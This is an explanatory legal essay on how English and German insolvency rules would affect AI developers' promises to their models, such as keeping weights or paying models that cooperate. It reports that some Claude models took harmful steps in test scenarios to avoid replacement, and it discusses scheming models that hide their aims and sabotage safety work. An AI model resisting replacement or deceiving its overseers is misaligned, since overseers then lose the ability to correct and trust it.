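# Disclaimer and election of onerous contracts in UK and German insolvency law, and what they mean for commitments to AI models

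## What developers have promised their models, and what insolvency does to a promise

When a company can no longer pay its debts, its directors usually lose control of it to an office-holder, who is a liquidator or an administrator in the United Kingdom and an insolvency administrator in Germany. The company remains a party to its contracts, some of which cost more to perform than they bring in. In a UK liquidation, which sells the company's assets, pays its creditors and ends in its dissolution, the liquidator can serve a notice called a disclaimer, which ends the company's rights and liabilities under an unprofitable contract. In a UK administration, which tries to rescue the company or its business, or to get creditors more than immediate liquidation would, the administrator cannot disclaim a contract but may leave it unperformed. In Germany, section 103 of the Insolvency Code (*Insolvenzordnung*)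 lets the administrator elect to perform or refuse a contract that neither side has finished performing. The other party to an abandoned contract usually gets a claim for money, which an insolvent company pays only in part.

Lawyers developed these rules for leases, supply contracts and half-built houses, but the rules may also apply to the promises AI developers have started to make about, and to, their own models. Neither the UK nor Germany treats a model as a legal person, so a human, a trust or a foundation (the promisee) would have to hold such a promise on its behalf. No reported case in either country seems to concern a promise of this kind, so we can only infer from the general rules how insolvency would affect one.

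### Promises already made

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has made the most definite promise so far. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), it promised to keep the weights of every model it releases to the public, and of every model it puts to significant internal use from then on, "for, at minimum, the lifetime of Anthropic as a company". Weights are the numbers, stored as files, that make up a trained AI model, and a developer that still has them can run the model again.

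Anthropic had several reasons for the storage promise. In fictional test scenarios, some Claude models had taken harmful steps to avoid replacement when they had no other way to object. Some users are attached to particular models, and researchers want to study old ones. Anthropic also thought models might have morally relevant preferences about their retirement, though it considered this the most speculative reason. It described the storage promise as a small, low-cost first step. It also promised to interview each model at retirement and record its preferences about future models, but did not commit to acting on them.

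By January 2026, Anthropic had added an exception to the promise and extended it. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the character Anthropic wants its models to have, says the company will preserve the weights for as long as it exists "except in extreme cases", such as a legal duty to delete them. It also says Anthropic will "try to find a way" to preserve them even if the company ceases to exist.

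An insolvent company continues to exist throughout liquidation, until it is dissolved, so a promise for the company's lifetime covers the period in which someone other than its management decides whether to keep paying for storage. Legal deletion is only an example of an extreme case, and an office-holder could argue that insolvency is another. After dissolution, nobody is left to try to preserve the weights, so any arrangement for that time has to be in place beforehand. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out this gap within days of the first announcement. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, he suggested that the company commit to having others take over the weights if it fails.

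The commitment still stood in December 2026. Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, its running list of which models are in service, repeats it as a commitment to long-term preservation. It also lists eight models that the company has retired since making the promise, from Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November. Anthropic did more for Opus 3 than the commitment required. According to the company's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying subscribers can still use the model. Opus 3 also has a newsletter for its essays, because it asked in its retirement interview for a way to share its reflections. Anthropic said that it was not committing to do the same for every model. Some critics think retirement itself is wrong. In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, an essay on behalf of the research group Anima Labs, Fiora Starlight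 (2026) argued that many models, especially the older Claude models, are strongly averse to it.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has made a looser promise. TechRadar's *Goodbye, ChatGPT-4* quotes his 1 May 2025 post, in which he said the company would keep GPT-4's weights on a special hard drive for future historians. This promise covers one model, sets no period, and is for the historians' benefit. In November 2025 Mowshowitz judged that Anthropic's steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies.

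### Paying models to cooperate

A developer that promises to store a model asks nothing of it in return. Some researchers want developers to go further and compensate models for cooperating, including models that may be misaligned (pursuing aims their developers did not intend). *Making deals with early schemers*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, sets out the case at length. A schemer is a misaligned model that hides its aims and behaves well while it waits for an opportunity. The proposal concerns early schemers, which have at most about a 1 per cent chance of ending up with significant control of the future.

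Such a model has poor alternatives to a deal. It can expect its developer to replace it with a more capable successor, which may well want different things, so sabotage in the successor's favour gains it little. The developer can offer terms now, and in exchange might get a demonstration of how the model deceives its overseers, a list of the security holes it has found, or an end to its sabotage of safety research. The payment would be a donation to a foundation whose trustees represent the model's interests. Redwood expects most of the money to sit in escrow until people can judge in hindsight whether the model kept its side, perhaps with much better tools for reading its motives than the parties had when they made the deal.

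Redwood regards credibility as the main difficulty. It draws on the political scientist James Fearon, who asked in 1995 why rational states go to war when both would prefer a bargain. One of his answers was that a state may be unable to bind itself to keep the bargain. Similarly, a model that confesses to scheming has already given the developer what it wanted, and must then wait to see whether the developer keeps its promise.

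A model checking whether developers keep their promises would find mixed evidence. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported a finding by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, that the largest developers had weakened key safety commitments. These were voluntary pledges to the public, so they are only indirect evidence about promises to models. Researchers did keep one small deal with a model. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes an experiment in which Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood and Kyle Fish of Anthropic gave Claude 3 Opus the chance to object to tasks instead of deceiving the experimenters, in some versions with a donation of up to $4,000 to causes of its choice. The model took the offer more than 75 per cent of the time, and the researchers donated $4,000. But the money changed its behaviour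 no more than a chance to take its objection to Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare, so the result is weak evidence that payment in particular persuades a model.

Another objection is that deals invite manipulation by both parties. Transformer gives the example of a hypothetical $5,000 offer for each piece of evidence of past scheming, which could lead a model to scheme, save the evidence and sell it. Redwood itself expects that some models with nothing to offer would come forward once their training data included news of such deals. Developers have an incentive to make sham offers to catch misaligned models, and they already routinely put models through invented scenarios.

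Redwood's reply on the models' side is to pay only models that really were scheming and could help. On the developers' side, Lukas Finnveden, Mia Taylor and Max Dalton have proposed honesty policies. Under these, a developer would attach a credible mark of honesty to its genuine offers and compensate any model it had deceived for a safety test.

Making payment depend on a later judgment screens out false confessions well enough, if that judgment is reliable. It does less to deter a model from scheming in order to sell the evidence, because that evidence would be genuine. A developer could buy only evidence of conduct from before its offer, but later models would know of the offer and might expect another. So the objection probably limits what it is sensible to buy, but doesn't rule out buying anything. Careful judgment also takes years, and a payment that is years away is worth something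 only if the money is still there. However, Redwood favours immediate payment where a model can show an immediate improvement, and insolvency poses little risk to a deal of that kind.

Most of this debate concerns developers that choose to break their promises, but a developer can also fail to pay without choosing to. Once it is insolvent, the decision whether to keep a promise passes to an office-holder who never made it and who owes duties to the creditors as a whole.

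### How an insolvent company pays

A company is insolvent, roughly, when it cannot pay its debts as they fall due or owes more than it owns. Without a special procedure, its creditors would race to collect. Whoever got a court judgment first would be paid in full, and slower creditors would get nothing. The race would also destroy value, because equipment that bailiffs seize piece by piece sells for less than a working business. Insolvency law replaces the race with collective payment. Creditors largely lose the power to enforce their debts individually. The office-holder gathers the assets, sells them or runs the business for a time, checks who is owed what, and pays creditors by rank, with everyone in a rank getting the same percentage of what they are owed.

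| Rank | UK liquidation | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the queue | Owners recover things the company merely held | Owners recover things the company merely held |
| From particular assets | Lenders with a fixed charge, a security over an identified asset | Creditors with security over particular assets, usually less a contribution to costs |
| Priority costs | Expenses of the liquidation | Costs of the proceedings and preferential liabilities of the estate |
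| Preferred debts | Some unpaid wages, then some taxes the company collected for the state | No general class of this kind |
| From a changing pool of assets | Lenders with a floating charge, a security over assets such as stock, after a slice for ordinary creditors | No direct equivalent |
| Ordinary insolvency claims | Unsecured debts from before the insolvency | Unsecured debts from before the insolvency |
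| Last | Interest since the liquidation began, then shareholders | Subordinated claims, including that interest and most shareholder loans, then shareholders |

A priority cost is a debt of the insolvency procedure itself, such as the office-holder's fees or electricity that the office-holder orders to keep a data centre running. Priority costs come early in the order of payment because nobody would otherwise supply an insolvent company. Most unsecured creditors, such as suppliers, customers claiming damages and bondholders without security, have ordinary insolvency claims, which come late in that order.

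The reason for a promise does not affect its rank in insolvency. Even a solemn promise to a model, if the law enforces it at all, ranks equally with an unpaid bill for office furniture unless a rule gives it priority. An office-holder who honoured it out of sympathy would be spending the other creditors' money and might be personally liable for their loss.

### Rights against the company and rights in a thing

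The top row of the table depends on the distinction between personal and property rights. A personal right entitles its holder to have someone do something, such as pay a debt, deliver goods or keep a file. It binds only the person who owes it, and an insolvent company does not have enough money to meet all its obligations. A property right is a right in a thing, and it generally binds everyone, including the office-holder.

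Suppose a storage firm fails. A customer who left a painting there still owns it and can take it home. Another customer, who paid ten years' rent in advance for a unit that is still empty, has only the firm's promise of future storage. The second customer may have paid more and still be far worse off. Lenders who take security in effect get a limited property right, which is why they are paid first from the asset that secures their loan.

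A promise to preserve a model's weights, on its own, gives the promisee only a personal right against the company. The company owns the disks, or rents space on somebody else's, and controls the files on them. If it wipes the files, the promisee can bring a claim but has no property to recover. A developer that wanted to give more would have to put assets where neither it nor its creditors could reach them, usually through a trust or a foundation.

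### A developer that pays 4 per cent

Some figures help to show how much turns on this. Take a developer that has failed. After its secured lenders, the priority costs and any preferred debts, 40 million is left for ordinary creditors (in pounds or euros, depending on the country), and their claims come to 1 billion. Each of them receives 4 per cent. Before it failed, the developer had made three promises for the benefit of one of its models:

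- *The storage promise:* it will keep the retired model's weights for 25 years, at a cost of 40,000 a year.
- *The payment promise:* it will pay the promisee 10 million, five years after the date of the insolvency, if the model is found to have cooperated.
- *The restraint promise:* it will not delete or retrain the model. This costs nothing to keep.

Even if all three promises bind the company, surviving its insolvency could mean three different things.

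The promises may be performed, so that the files stay on a working disk, the 10 million is paid in year five, and nobody retrains the model. The developer intended this when it made the promises, but for the payment promise it is also the outcome the other creditors would most resent. Paying the 10 million in full would take a quarter of the money available to them and cut their return from 4 per cent to about 3. Someone would also have to keep performing the promises for 5 or 25 years, far longer than an office-holder will normally want to keep a failed company in existence.

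The promise may instead turn into a money claim. The promisee then has an ordinary insolvency claim for the value of what the company failed to do. The storage promise would have cost 1 million over its life, ignoring any discount for payment in advance, so a payout of 4 per cent is 40,000, enough for one of the 25 years. That year of storage is useless unless somebody also hands over the files, and if the office-holder has wiped them, money cannot restore the model.

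The payment promise is easier to convert into a money claim, because it was already a promise of money. The most it could be worth is 400,000. In England, an office-holder estimates the value of a debt that is still uncertain. If the office-holder saw a 50% chance of a finding that the model had cooperated, they might admit the claim at half the maximum, or 200,000, less a deduction for the five-year wait. It is unclear who would make that finding once the developer's researchers had left.

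The risk of insolvency also lowers the value of the promise from the day the developer makes it. A promisee who sees a one-in-five chance that the developer will fail before paying should value the 10 million at 8.08 million (four-fifths of the full sum, plus a fifth of the 400,000). This figure doesn't account for any doubt about the developer's honesty or the model's own conduct. Raising the offer to about 12.4 million would bring its expected value back to 10 million. Redwood accepts that higher offers can compensate for weak credibility, but warns that implausibly high ones weaken it further.

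The restraint promise is the weakest of the three as a money claim. A promisee would have trouble showing any financial loss from its breach, and without a loss the 4 per cent dividend would pay nothing. The promise is also the cheapest to keep, but it could still reduce what creditors receive, because the weights may be among the most valuable assets the developer has left and a buyer barred from retraining them will probably offer less.

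In the remaining case, the assets behind the promise were never available to the creditors, so it matters much less if the contract with the company fails completely. If an independent body already owns a copy of the weights and a fund to store them, the office-holder has no say over either. The same is true of 10 million that left the developer's ownership before it failed, provided that no rule allows the office-holder to reclaim it. The developer has to pay for this protection while it is still solvent, whereas a bare promise costs it nothing until it has to perform. The protection is also weaker for the restraint promise than for the other two, because the independent body's copy guards against deletion but does not stop a buyer of the developer's own copy from retraining that copy.

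## Whether the promise binds in English and German contract law

An office-holder can disclaim a contract, or elect not to perform it, only if a contract exists. If nobody can enforce the developer's promise, the office-holder can stop paying for storage, and nobody can claim even 4 per cent of the cost. Whether anyone can enforce the promise is a question of ordinary contract law, and in both countries much depends on to whom the developer made it and in what form.

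### A model cannot hold the promise itself

Only an entity with legal personality, the capacity to hold rights and owe duties, can be a party to a contract. *AI and the Law* (2025), by the Law Commission, the official law reform body for England and Wales, describes legal personality as a bundle of rights and obligations that commonly includes owning property, making contracts, and suing in one's own name. AI systems do not currently have it. Legal systems have extended it to temples in India and a river in New Zealand, but the Commission raised this for AI only as a "perhaps radical" option and made no proposal.

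The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that publishes statements on how English private law applies to new technology, took the same view of the current law in July 2026. According to the law firm Freshfields' summary, *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the Taskforce also saw no special difficulty in contracts about AI. So a model can be the subject of a developer's contract but not a party to it.

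The position in Germany is the same. Hawighorst (2026), in *Rechtssubjektivität für Künstliche Intelligenz*, a doctoral thesis on whether AI should become a legal subject, explains that only natural persons (humans) and juristic persons (such as companies) can currently make a valid declaration, be party to a legal relationship or sue. AI systems are legal objects, so other people can make contracts about them. In *DABUS* (2024), the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, refused to let Stephen Thaler name his AI system as the inventor of a food container, partly because an inventor must be able to hold rights. The decision is weak evidence about contracts, since companies can make contracts even though they cannot be inventors either.

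Salib and Goldstein (2024), in *AI Risk and the Law of AGI*, propose changing the law so that highly capable AI systems can make contracts, hold property and bring basic claims for wrongs done to them. They argue that humans and misaligned systems would otherwise each have reason to attack first, and that a long series of small, enforceable trades would make peace worth more to both sides than attack. Even under their proposal, a model with only a contract would be an ordinary creditor if its developer became insolvent.

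### Contracting with people the model trusts

Cleo Nardo's *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (2025) avoids the problem by using human intermediaries, an idea Nardo credits to a discussion with the law professor Gabriel Weil. The developer makes a separate contract with each of several people whom the model trusts. Each person promises to recommend publicly that AI systems work for the developer. In return, the developer promises that person a compensation package if the models turn out to have behaved as agreed and there is good reason to think the models would spend the money acceptably.

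Each person then promises the model that they will spend the package as it asks, along with any settlement they win in court if the developer refuses to pay. No court would enforce this promise to the model. The model therefore has to trust the people, and trust the courts to treat human claimants as they usually do, but it does not have to trust the developer or hope for a sympathetic ruling on AI rights. Nardo suggests that models choose several people, from different countries, in case one proves unreliable.

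In the comments on the proposal, a reader objected that a model could hardly tell whether the developer had signed such contracts or made them up for a test. Nardo agreed that this was a big problem and had no clever solution. But Nardo thought a model with free access to the outside world would be harder to fool, because a developer can fake an email from a trusted person more easily than a video call. Nardo had also come to think that credibility would depend mostly on particular people's habit of keeping promises, and less on any legal mechanism.

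Using several promisees does not reduce the loss from the developer's insolvency. If the developer in the running example had promised 1 million to each of ten people, instead of 10 million to one, each would receive at most 40,000, for the same total of 400,000. A trusted person could also become insolvent. Money that reaches them is legally their own, and a promise the model cannot enforce will not keep the money from their creditors or heirs.

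### Consideration, deeds and third parties in England

In English law a promise binds if the promisee gives something in return for it (consideration) or if the promisor makes it in a deed. Consideration must have some value in the eyes of the law, but it need not match the value of the promise, because courts do not ask whether a bargain was a good one. A promise to make a public recommendation is probably enough to support a promise of 10 million.

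The scheme depends on the recommendation because consideration has to come from the promisee, and the model's cooperation, which is what the developer really wants, comes from the model. A developer that told a trusted person "we will pay you if the model cooperates" would be promising a conditional gift, and English courts do not enforce a gift promise made in an ordinary letter. The recommendation would not usually count as consideration if the developer promised the money only afterwards, out of gratitude.

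A promise made by deed binds without consideration. A deed is a written document that makes clear on its face that it is a deed. A company can execute one through two authorised signatories, or one director in front of a witness. The promisee has 12 years from a breach to sue, compared with six for an ordinary contract, which is useful if the parties expect to argue about a model's conduct long afterwards.

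Even under a deed, a promisee who gave nothing in return can generally claim only money. Courts will not order the developer to perform, because such orders come from equity, a body of rules that does not help people who gave nothing for a promise. This hardly affects the payment promise, but it matters a great deal for the restraint promise, whose breach may cause the promisee no financial loss. A promisee who cares about deletion or retraining should therefore give something of real value in return, even if the developer signs a deed.

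The Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 lets someone outside a contract enforce one of its terms if the contract expressly allows it, or if the term purports to benefit them and the contract does not show that the parties intended otherwise. Only a "person" has this right, so the Act cannot help a model directly, but it could help a foundation. The contract must identify the third party by name, class or description, but the third party does not have to exist yet or give any consideration. A developer could therefore hire a research institute to study its models and agree, as part of the price, to pay 10 million to a foundation set up later for a model's benefit. Once the foundation exists and has told the developer that it accepts, the developer and the institute cannot normally cancel its right without its consent. The foundation's right still depends on there being a contract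 between the developer and the institute.

### Gifts and reciprocal contracts in Germany

German law has no doctrine of consideration, so two parties who agree and intend to be bound have a contract even if only one of them gives anything. But section 518 of the Civil Code (*Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch*) requires a notary to record a promise to make a gift. Without the notary the promise is void, although handing over the gift cures the defect. If a German developer signed a letter promising 10 million to a foundation for nothing in return, and no notary recorded the promise, it would not owe the foundation the money.

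This rule applies less clearly to the storage and restraint promises. A gift enriches someone else out of the giver's own assets, and a developer that keeps its own files on its own disks transfers nothing to the promisee. A court might decide that such a promise needs no notary, but it might equally decide that a company that made the promise so informally never meant to bind itself. Notarising the promise would deal with both doubts.

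Nardo's scheme is meant to create a reciprocal contract, in which the recommendation is given in exchange for the money. Under section 320 of the Civil Code, each party to such a contract can generally withhold performance until the other performs. German courts give parties wide freedom to decide what a service is worth to them, but if both sides understood that most of the 10 million was a gift, a court could treat the deal as partly a gift and require a notary. An English court would have no reason to ask whether part of the money was a gift.

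The classification also matters once the developer is insolvent, because the administrator's election under section 103 applies only to reciprocal contracts, and a claim to a gift ranks behind ordinary insolvency claims. If a trusted person owed only one recommendation and made it years ago, they have finished performing and section 103 no longer applies. It may still apply if they have to keep recommending the developer.

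Section 328 of the Civil Code works much like the English Act. It lets the parties to a contract give a third party its own right to demand performance. The third party must be able to hold rights, which again excludes the model but allows a foundation. Unless the contract provides otherwise, the person who made the deal can also insist that the developer perform for the third party, without having to show a loss of their own. But if the developer receives nothing from that person either, the notary rule may still apply.

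### A published commitment

As far as has been reported, no developer has signed a deed or gone to a notary for its models. Anthropic published its storage promise on its website. The nearest commercial comparison is a letter of comfort, in which a parent company reassures a bank lending to its subsidiary without guaranteeing the loan.

The leading English case is *Kleinwort Benson Ltd v Malaysia Mining Corporation*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1989. A parent company had refused to guarantee a bank's loan to its subsidiary, and wrote instead that "it is our policy to ensure" that the subsidiary could always meet its liabilities to the bank. The tin market then collapsed and the subsidiary could not pay. The trial judge held that the sentence bound the parent, but the Court of Appeal disagreed. As *Reflections on Letters of Comfort* (1991) explains, the appeal judges read the sentence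 as a statement of the parent's policy at the time, not a promise to keep it. They contrasted it with a firmer sentence in the same letter, in which the parent confirmed that it would not reduce its stake until the bank had its money back. In the court's view, the parent had accepted "a moral responsibility only". The decision has critics, and later that year an Australian judge declined to follow it.

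Firmer wording can create a legal obligation. In an earlier English case, a parent company undertook to take over its subsidiary's debts to a leasing company if it sold the subsidiary to a buyer the leasing company found unacceptable. The courts treated the undertaking as legally binding, but the leasing company lost because it had waited too long to object to the buyer.

By this test, Anthropic's wording is fairly strong. The company wrote "we are committing to preserving the weights", which concerns its future conduct and not just its present policy. Its refusal to make the same commitment about its models' preferences suggests it had this difference in mind. An English court could well read the commitment to preserve the weights as a real promise.

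The promise would probably fail anyway, because nobody gave anything for it, whereas the bank in *Kleinwort Benson* had lent money. English courts can find a contract in an announcement to the public, as they did in *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company* (1893). The company had advertised £100 to anyone who used its product as directed and still caught influenza, and it had to pay. But it had asked readers to do something in return, which Anthropic did not. A subscriber who stayed with Claude because of the announcement would have relied on it, but in English law reliance alone does not usually create a new right to sue for performance. American law, which may well govern Anthropic's statement, gives reliance more weight.

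German writers divide letters of comfort into soft ones, which express goodwill, and hard ones, which bind the issuer. According to *Reflections on Letters of Comfort*, a letter is hard if the issuer takes on a commitment, such as keeping the subsidiary able to pay, rather than only describing its present intentions. Anthropic's word "committing" fits the hard category, but a hard letter has a recipient. One German account treats it as a contract for the benefit of a third party, and another as a contract that the recipient must accept, at least by implication. Anthropic made its promise on a web page, and it is hard to identify anyone who accepted it. German law binds a person who publicly offers a reward for some act even if nobody accepts the offer, but Anthropic offered no reward. If a court did find a contract with some reader, it might still be invalid because it was not notarized.

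A published commitment of this kind is probably not legally binding in either country, even if the company means it sincerely. The company could easily fix this by repeating the same words in a deed, or before a notary, in favour of a foundation.

### When the lifetime of a company ends

Suppose a developer did this and kept Anthropic's wording, promising to store the weights for "the lifetime" of the company. In England that lifetime ends at dissolution, normally about three months after the liquidator files a final account. A court can later restore the company to the register, usually within six years, and the company then counts as having existed all along. That would formally revive the promise, possibly long after someone had deleted the weights.

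The opening of insolvency proceedings "dissolves" a German limited company (*Auflösung*), but this only changes the company's purpose from trading to winding up. The company continues to exist until it has no assets left and the court deletes it from the commercial register. An administrator who argued that the company's lifetime ended when the proceedings opened would probably lose, but wording the promise more clearly would prevent the argument.

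Under either country's rules, the formula gives the promisee very little in an insolvency. A liquidator who expected to finish within two years would value the storage promise at two years' cost, or 80,000. Four per cent of that is 3,200, compared with 40,000 for the fixed 25 years. The office-holder also has considerable control over how long the company, and therefore the promise, lasts.

The formula works worst if the business continues after the company is dissolved. A buyer may take over the models, staff and brand and carry on under the same name, while the promise stays with the old company. Users would think the developer still existed, but in law its lifetime would be over. A careful drafter would therefore promise storage for a fixed number of years and name a body to receive the files if the company is dissolved before then.

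## How an English liquidator disclaims a contract, and what the promisee is left with

Suppose the developer in the running example has made its three promises to a foundation in a deed enforceable in an English court, with the storage period fixed at 25 years. The developer then fails and goes into liquidation. The liquidator will find it hard to close the company down while it owes the foundation another two decades of storage.

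Any liquidator can stop performing a contract, but the promisee need not treat the contract as over, so the company's obligations may continue. The insolvency scholar Roy Goode, in a passage that appears in the Court of Appeal's decision in *Squires & Ors v AIG Europe (UK) Ltd & Anor* (2006), described this as a stalemate and disclaimer as the way out. A disclaimer ends the company's side of the contract whether or not the other party agrees.

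### The power to disclaim

Section 178 of the Insolvency Act 1986 lets the liquidator of a company in England and Wales disclaim onerous property. This means an unprofitable contract, or any other property that is hard to sell or may oblige its owner to pay money or do something burdensome. The developer's promises would have to count as unprofitable contracts for a liquidator to disclaim them. The second category could matter for the model's weights.

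*Disclaimers*, the Insolvency Service's guidance for official receivers (public officials who often act as liquidators), sets out how a liquidator disclaims a contract by notice. The liquidator identifies the contract unambiguously on a statutory form, then signs and dates the form. For an ordinary contract, the disclaimer takes effect on that date. The liquidator has seven business days to send copies to the other parties, so the foundation might not learn for a week that the promise made to it had ended.

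The liquidator does not need a court's permission to disclaim, and can do so even after trying to sell the property or using it as the company's own. For example, a liquidator who spent six months offering the weights to buyers, and paid for storage in the meantime, could still disclaim the promise to store them.

A promisee who wants an answer sooner can demand one in writing. The liquidator then has 28 days to disclaim the contract, unless a court allows longer. Under section 178, a liquidator who misses the deadline can no longer disclaim. The official guidance goes further and treats the missed deadline as adoption of the contract, with all its obligations. A foundation whose demand went unanswered would still have a promise from an insolvent company, and the liquidator could still leave that promise unperformed.

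Once the liquidator disclaims, the company's rights and liabilities under the contract end. Other people's rights and liabilities change only as far as necessary to release the company. Anyone who suffers a loss as a result becomes a creditor for that amount and can prove for it, which means submitting a claim in the liquidation.

A liquidator can disclaim a whole contract but not part of one, as the barrister Nick Grant notes in *Disclaimer*, citing a case from 1882. A developer can therefore strengthen the storage promise by putting it in a contract that also brings in money. If a research institute pays a yearly fee for access to the developer's models under the same contract, the liquidator cannot disclaim the promise without giving up the fee. The liquidator could keep the contract and break the promise, but the institute might then be entitled to stop paying.

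### What makes a contract unprofitable

The Act does not define an unprofitable contract. The leading decision is *Squires v AIG*, usually called *SSSL* after one of the companies. It arose from the collapse of the Save group, which ran about 400 petrol stations. The group's parent company bought the petrol, borrowed from banks and lent money to a subsidiary that owned the stations. The insurer AIG gave the customs authority a bond securing the group's fuel duty, so that the group could defer paying it. In return, the parent and its subsidiaries agreed in a 1997 deed to reimburse AIG, and not to claim as creditors in one another's insolvencies until AIG had been repaid in full.

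Both companies went into liquidation in 2002. The subsidiary had about £39 million left to distribute, and the parent's main asset was the roughly £127 million that the subsidiary owed it. The parent would receive about £27 million if it could claim, but if the deed held, it would get nothing and AIG, the banks and the subsidiary's trade creditors would share the money. The parent's liquidators therefore wanted to disclaim the deed.

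The trial judge and the Court of Appeal both relied on five principles that an Australian judge had drawn from earlier cases:

- A contract is unprofitable if it commits the company to continuing expense that harms the creditors, presumably because the company gets too little in return.
- It must involve liabilities that still lie in the future.
- A contract qualifies if it would delay the winding-up, because it takes a long time to perform and requires spending that the company may not recover.
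- Financial disadvantage alone has never been enough.
- Nor is it enough that the company could have made a better bargain.

Lord Justice Chadwick thought the delay was critical. In his view, a contract is unprofitable if performing it would prevent the liquidator from selling the assets and paying the creditors within a reasonable time.

The deed did not meet this test, even though it deprived the parent's creditors of about £27 million. The clause that caused this loss only required the parent to refrain from claiming, which took no money or work. The trial judge had also said that the parent had already received what it bargained for, and that it would be wrong to look only at what it still had to give in return.

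Chadwick thought a liquidator could disclaim the same deed in some circumstances. If AIG had still been able to demand an unknown amount of cash from a solvent company, the liquidator might have been unable to pay out the company's money. The result might also have been different if the ban on claiming could have been lifted one day. But AIG expected to recover about 70 per cent of its money at best, so the ban was in practice permanent.

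### Which of the three promises a liquidator could disclaim

The storage promise is an easy case because it costs money every year and brings in none, and a liquidator who chose to perform it could not close the company until the 2050s.

It is less clear whether the liquidator can disclaim the payment promise, because a disclaimer cannot end an obligation that has fully accrued. The Court of Appeal quoted another Australian judge, who thought that a liquidator might be able to disclaim an obligation that depended on an unmet condition, and that this could be a question of degree. The 10 million depends on a finding that nobody has made, and waiting five years for it would delay the winding-up. But if the foundation has done everything it agreed to do, the liquidator can treat the promise as a debt of uncertain amount, estimate its value and pay a dividend on it. The liquidator would then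 have no need to disclaim, and choosing between disclaiming the promise and valuing it as a debt affects only how they discount the claim.

The restraint promise is very similar to the clause in *SSSL*. It requires no spending and does not stop the liquidator from selling the weights. A buyer would probably offer less for them, but that is only a financial disadvantage. The parent in *SSSL* lost the whole value of its main asset and still could not disclaim.

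A plain promise not to delete or retrain a model probably isn't an unprofitable contract, so a liquidator probably could not disclaim it. However, the same Australian judge included restrictions on the use of property among the liabilities that a disclaimer could end, so a promise isn't safe from disclaimer just because it is a promise not to do something. A foundation that gave nothing in return also could not argue, as AIG could, that the company had already received the benefit of the bargain.

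That may still be of little practical use to the foundation. If the liquidator breaks the promise, the damages are an ordinary insolvency claim. The liquidators in *SSSL* offered to pay AIG's damages in full as an expense of the liquidation, but the trial judge held that he had no power to order this. An injunction, a court order forbidding the breach, would be worth much more. The Court of Appeal agreed that a court should grant an injunction if necessary to enforce AIG's clause, and the liquidators accepted that a claim paid only in part would not have compensated AIG adequately.

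A foundation could make the same argument, but only if it had given something for the promise. The argument would be stronger if the deed stated that the restraint was meant to apply in insolvency, because the Court of Appeal gave weight to AIG's clause having been written for insolvency.

The restraint promise also leaves the weights unprotected after a sale, because a liquidator who sells them has neither deleted nor retrained them, and the buyer has promised nothing. The developer could close this gap by also promising to sell only to a buyer who accepts the same restraint. But this would restrict the sale itself, and if no buyer would accept the condition, the liquidator could argue that it prevented them from selling the company's assets. A restraint promise that gives the model more protection may therefore be easier to disclaim.

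Assuming that the restraint costs nothing is also a simplification, because somebody has to pay to store the files. If "not deleting" includes paying the hosting bill, the restraint is a promise to provide storage, which the liquidator can disclaim. If it does not, the liquidator can stop paying and let the hosting company delete the files.

### Challenging a disclaimer

A promisee who thinks the liquidator had no power to disclaim can ask a court to decide whether the contract was unprofitable. The court in *SSSL* decided that for itself. It is much harder to challenge a liquidator who had the power and used it harshly.

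The main authority is *Re Hans Place Ltd*, which the *Estates Gazette*, a property journal, reported in full. A company rented two buildings in London for £175,000 a year from a landlord that paid £10,500 a year for them under its own lease. The businessman who controlled the company had personally guaranteed its rent. His lawyers told him that if the company went into liquidation and the liquidator disclaimed the lease, his guarantee would end too. On a single day in November 1991, the company appointed a liquidator, the businessman formally demanded a decision on whether to disclaim the lease, and the liquidator disclaimed it.

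The landlord asked the court to weigh its loss against the benefit to the company's creditors. Judges had done this for decades while liquidators needed permission to disclaim. The judge held that Parliament had ended the practice by removing the need for permission, and that a court would now interfere only if the liquidator had acted in bad faith or perversely. The *Estates Gazette*'s shorter note of the case, *Cavendish Offices & Houses Investments Ltd v Adams*, describes a perverse decision as one that no properly advised liquidator would have made. The landlord did not allege bad faith, and disclaiming the lease that had ruined the company was not perverse.

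Under this test, serious harm to the promisee is not enough to undo a disclaimer. Even a judge convinced that deleting a model was a grave wrong would have to ask whether a properly advised liquidator could have chosen to save 40,000 a year, and the answer would almost certainly be yes. A challenge may also come too late, because the disclaimer may take effect before the notice arrives and no ruling can restore files that the liquidator has wiped. A foundation that wanted to keep the files would do better to approach the liquidator in the first days of the liquidation and offer to take a copy at its own expense.

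### How much the claim is worth

The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, settled how to measure the loss in *Christopher Moran Holdings Ltd v Bairstow and another* (1999), which lawyers call *Park Air Services* after the tenant. The tenant had a 25-year lease of a London office at £160,000 a year, more than four times the market rent at the time. It was solvent but went into voluntary liquidation, and its liquidators disclaimed the lease. The landlord first claimed £5.3 million, the rent it would lose less the rent it could expect from new tenants, with no reduction for being paid early.

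The judges held that the landlord should receive the same amount as damages for breach of contract. This meant discounting the future rent, because money today is worth more than the same sum in ten years' time. They took the discount rate from the yield on government bonds of similar length. The trial judge had put that yield at 8.5 per cent but used somewhat higher rates, which produced an award of £1.05 million. The Court of Appeal had awarded £2.5 million because it allowed no discount.

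The first-instance judgment in the same case reviews two older decisions that would matter to a promisee. In one, from 1871, the Court of Appeal refused to reduce a landlord's claim on the ground that an insolvent tenant would have paid only part of the rent anyway. By the same reasoning, a promisee's claim is worth what a solvent developer would have owed, and the promisee receives the 4 per cent dividend on that full amount.

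In the other decision, from 1879, a tenant had a 21-year lease but could leave after seven years, and the landlord could claim only for those seven. If a developer reserves the right to stop storing a model on a year's notice, the promisee may therefore be able to claim for only one year's storage. Anthropic's exception for "extreme cases" could raise the same problem if it covers insolvency.

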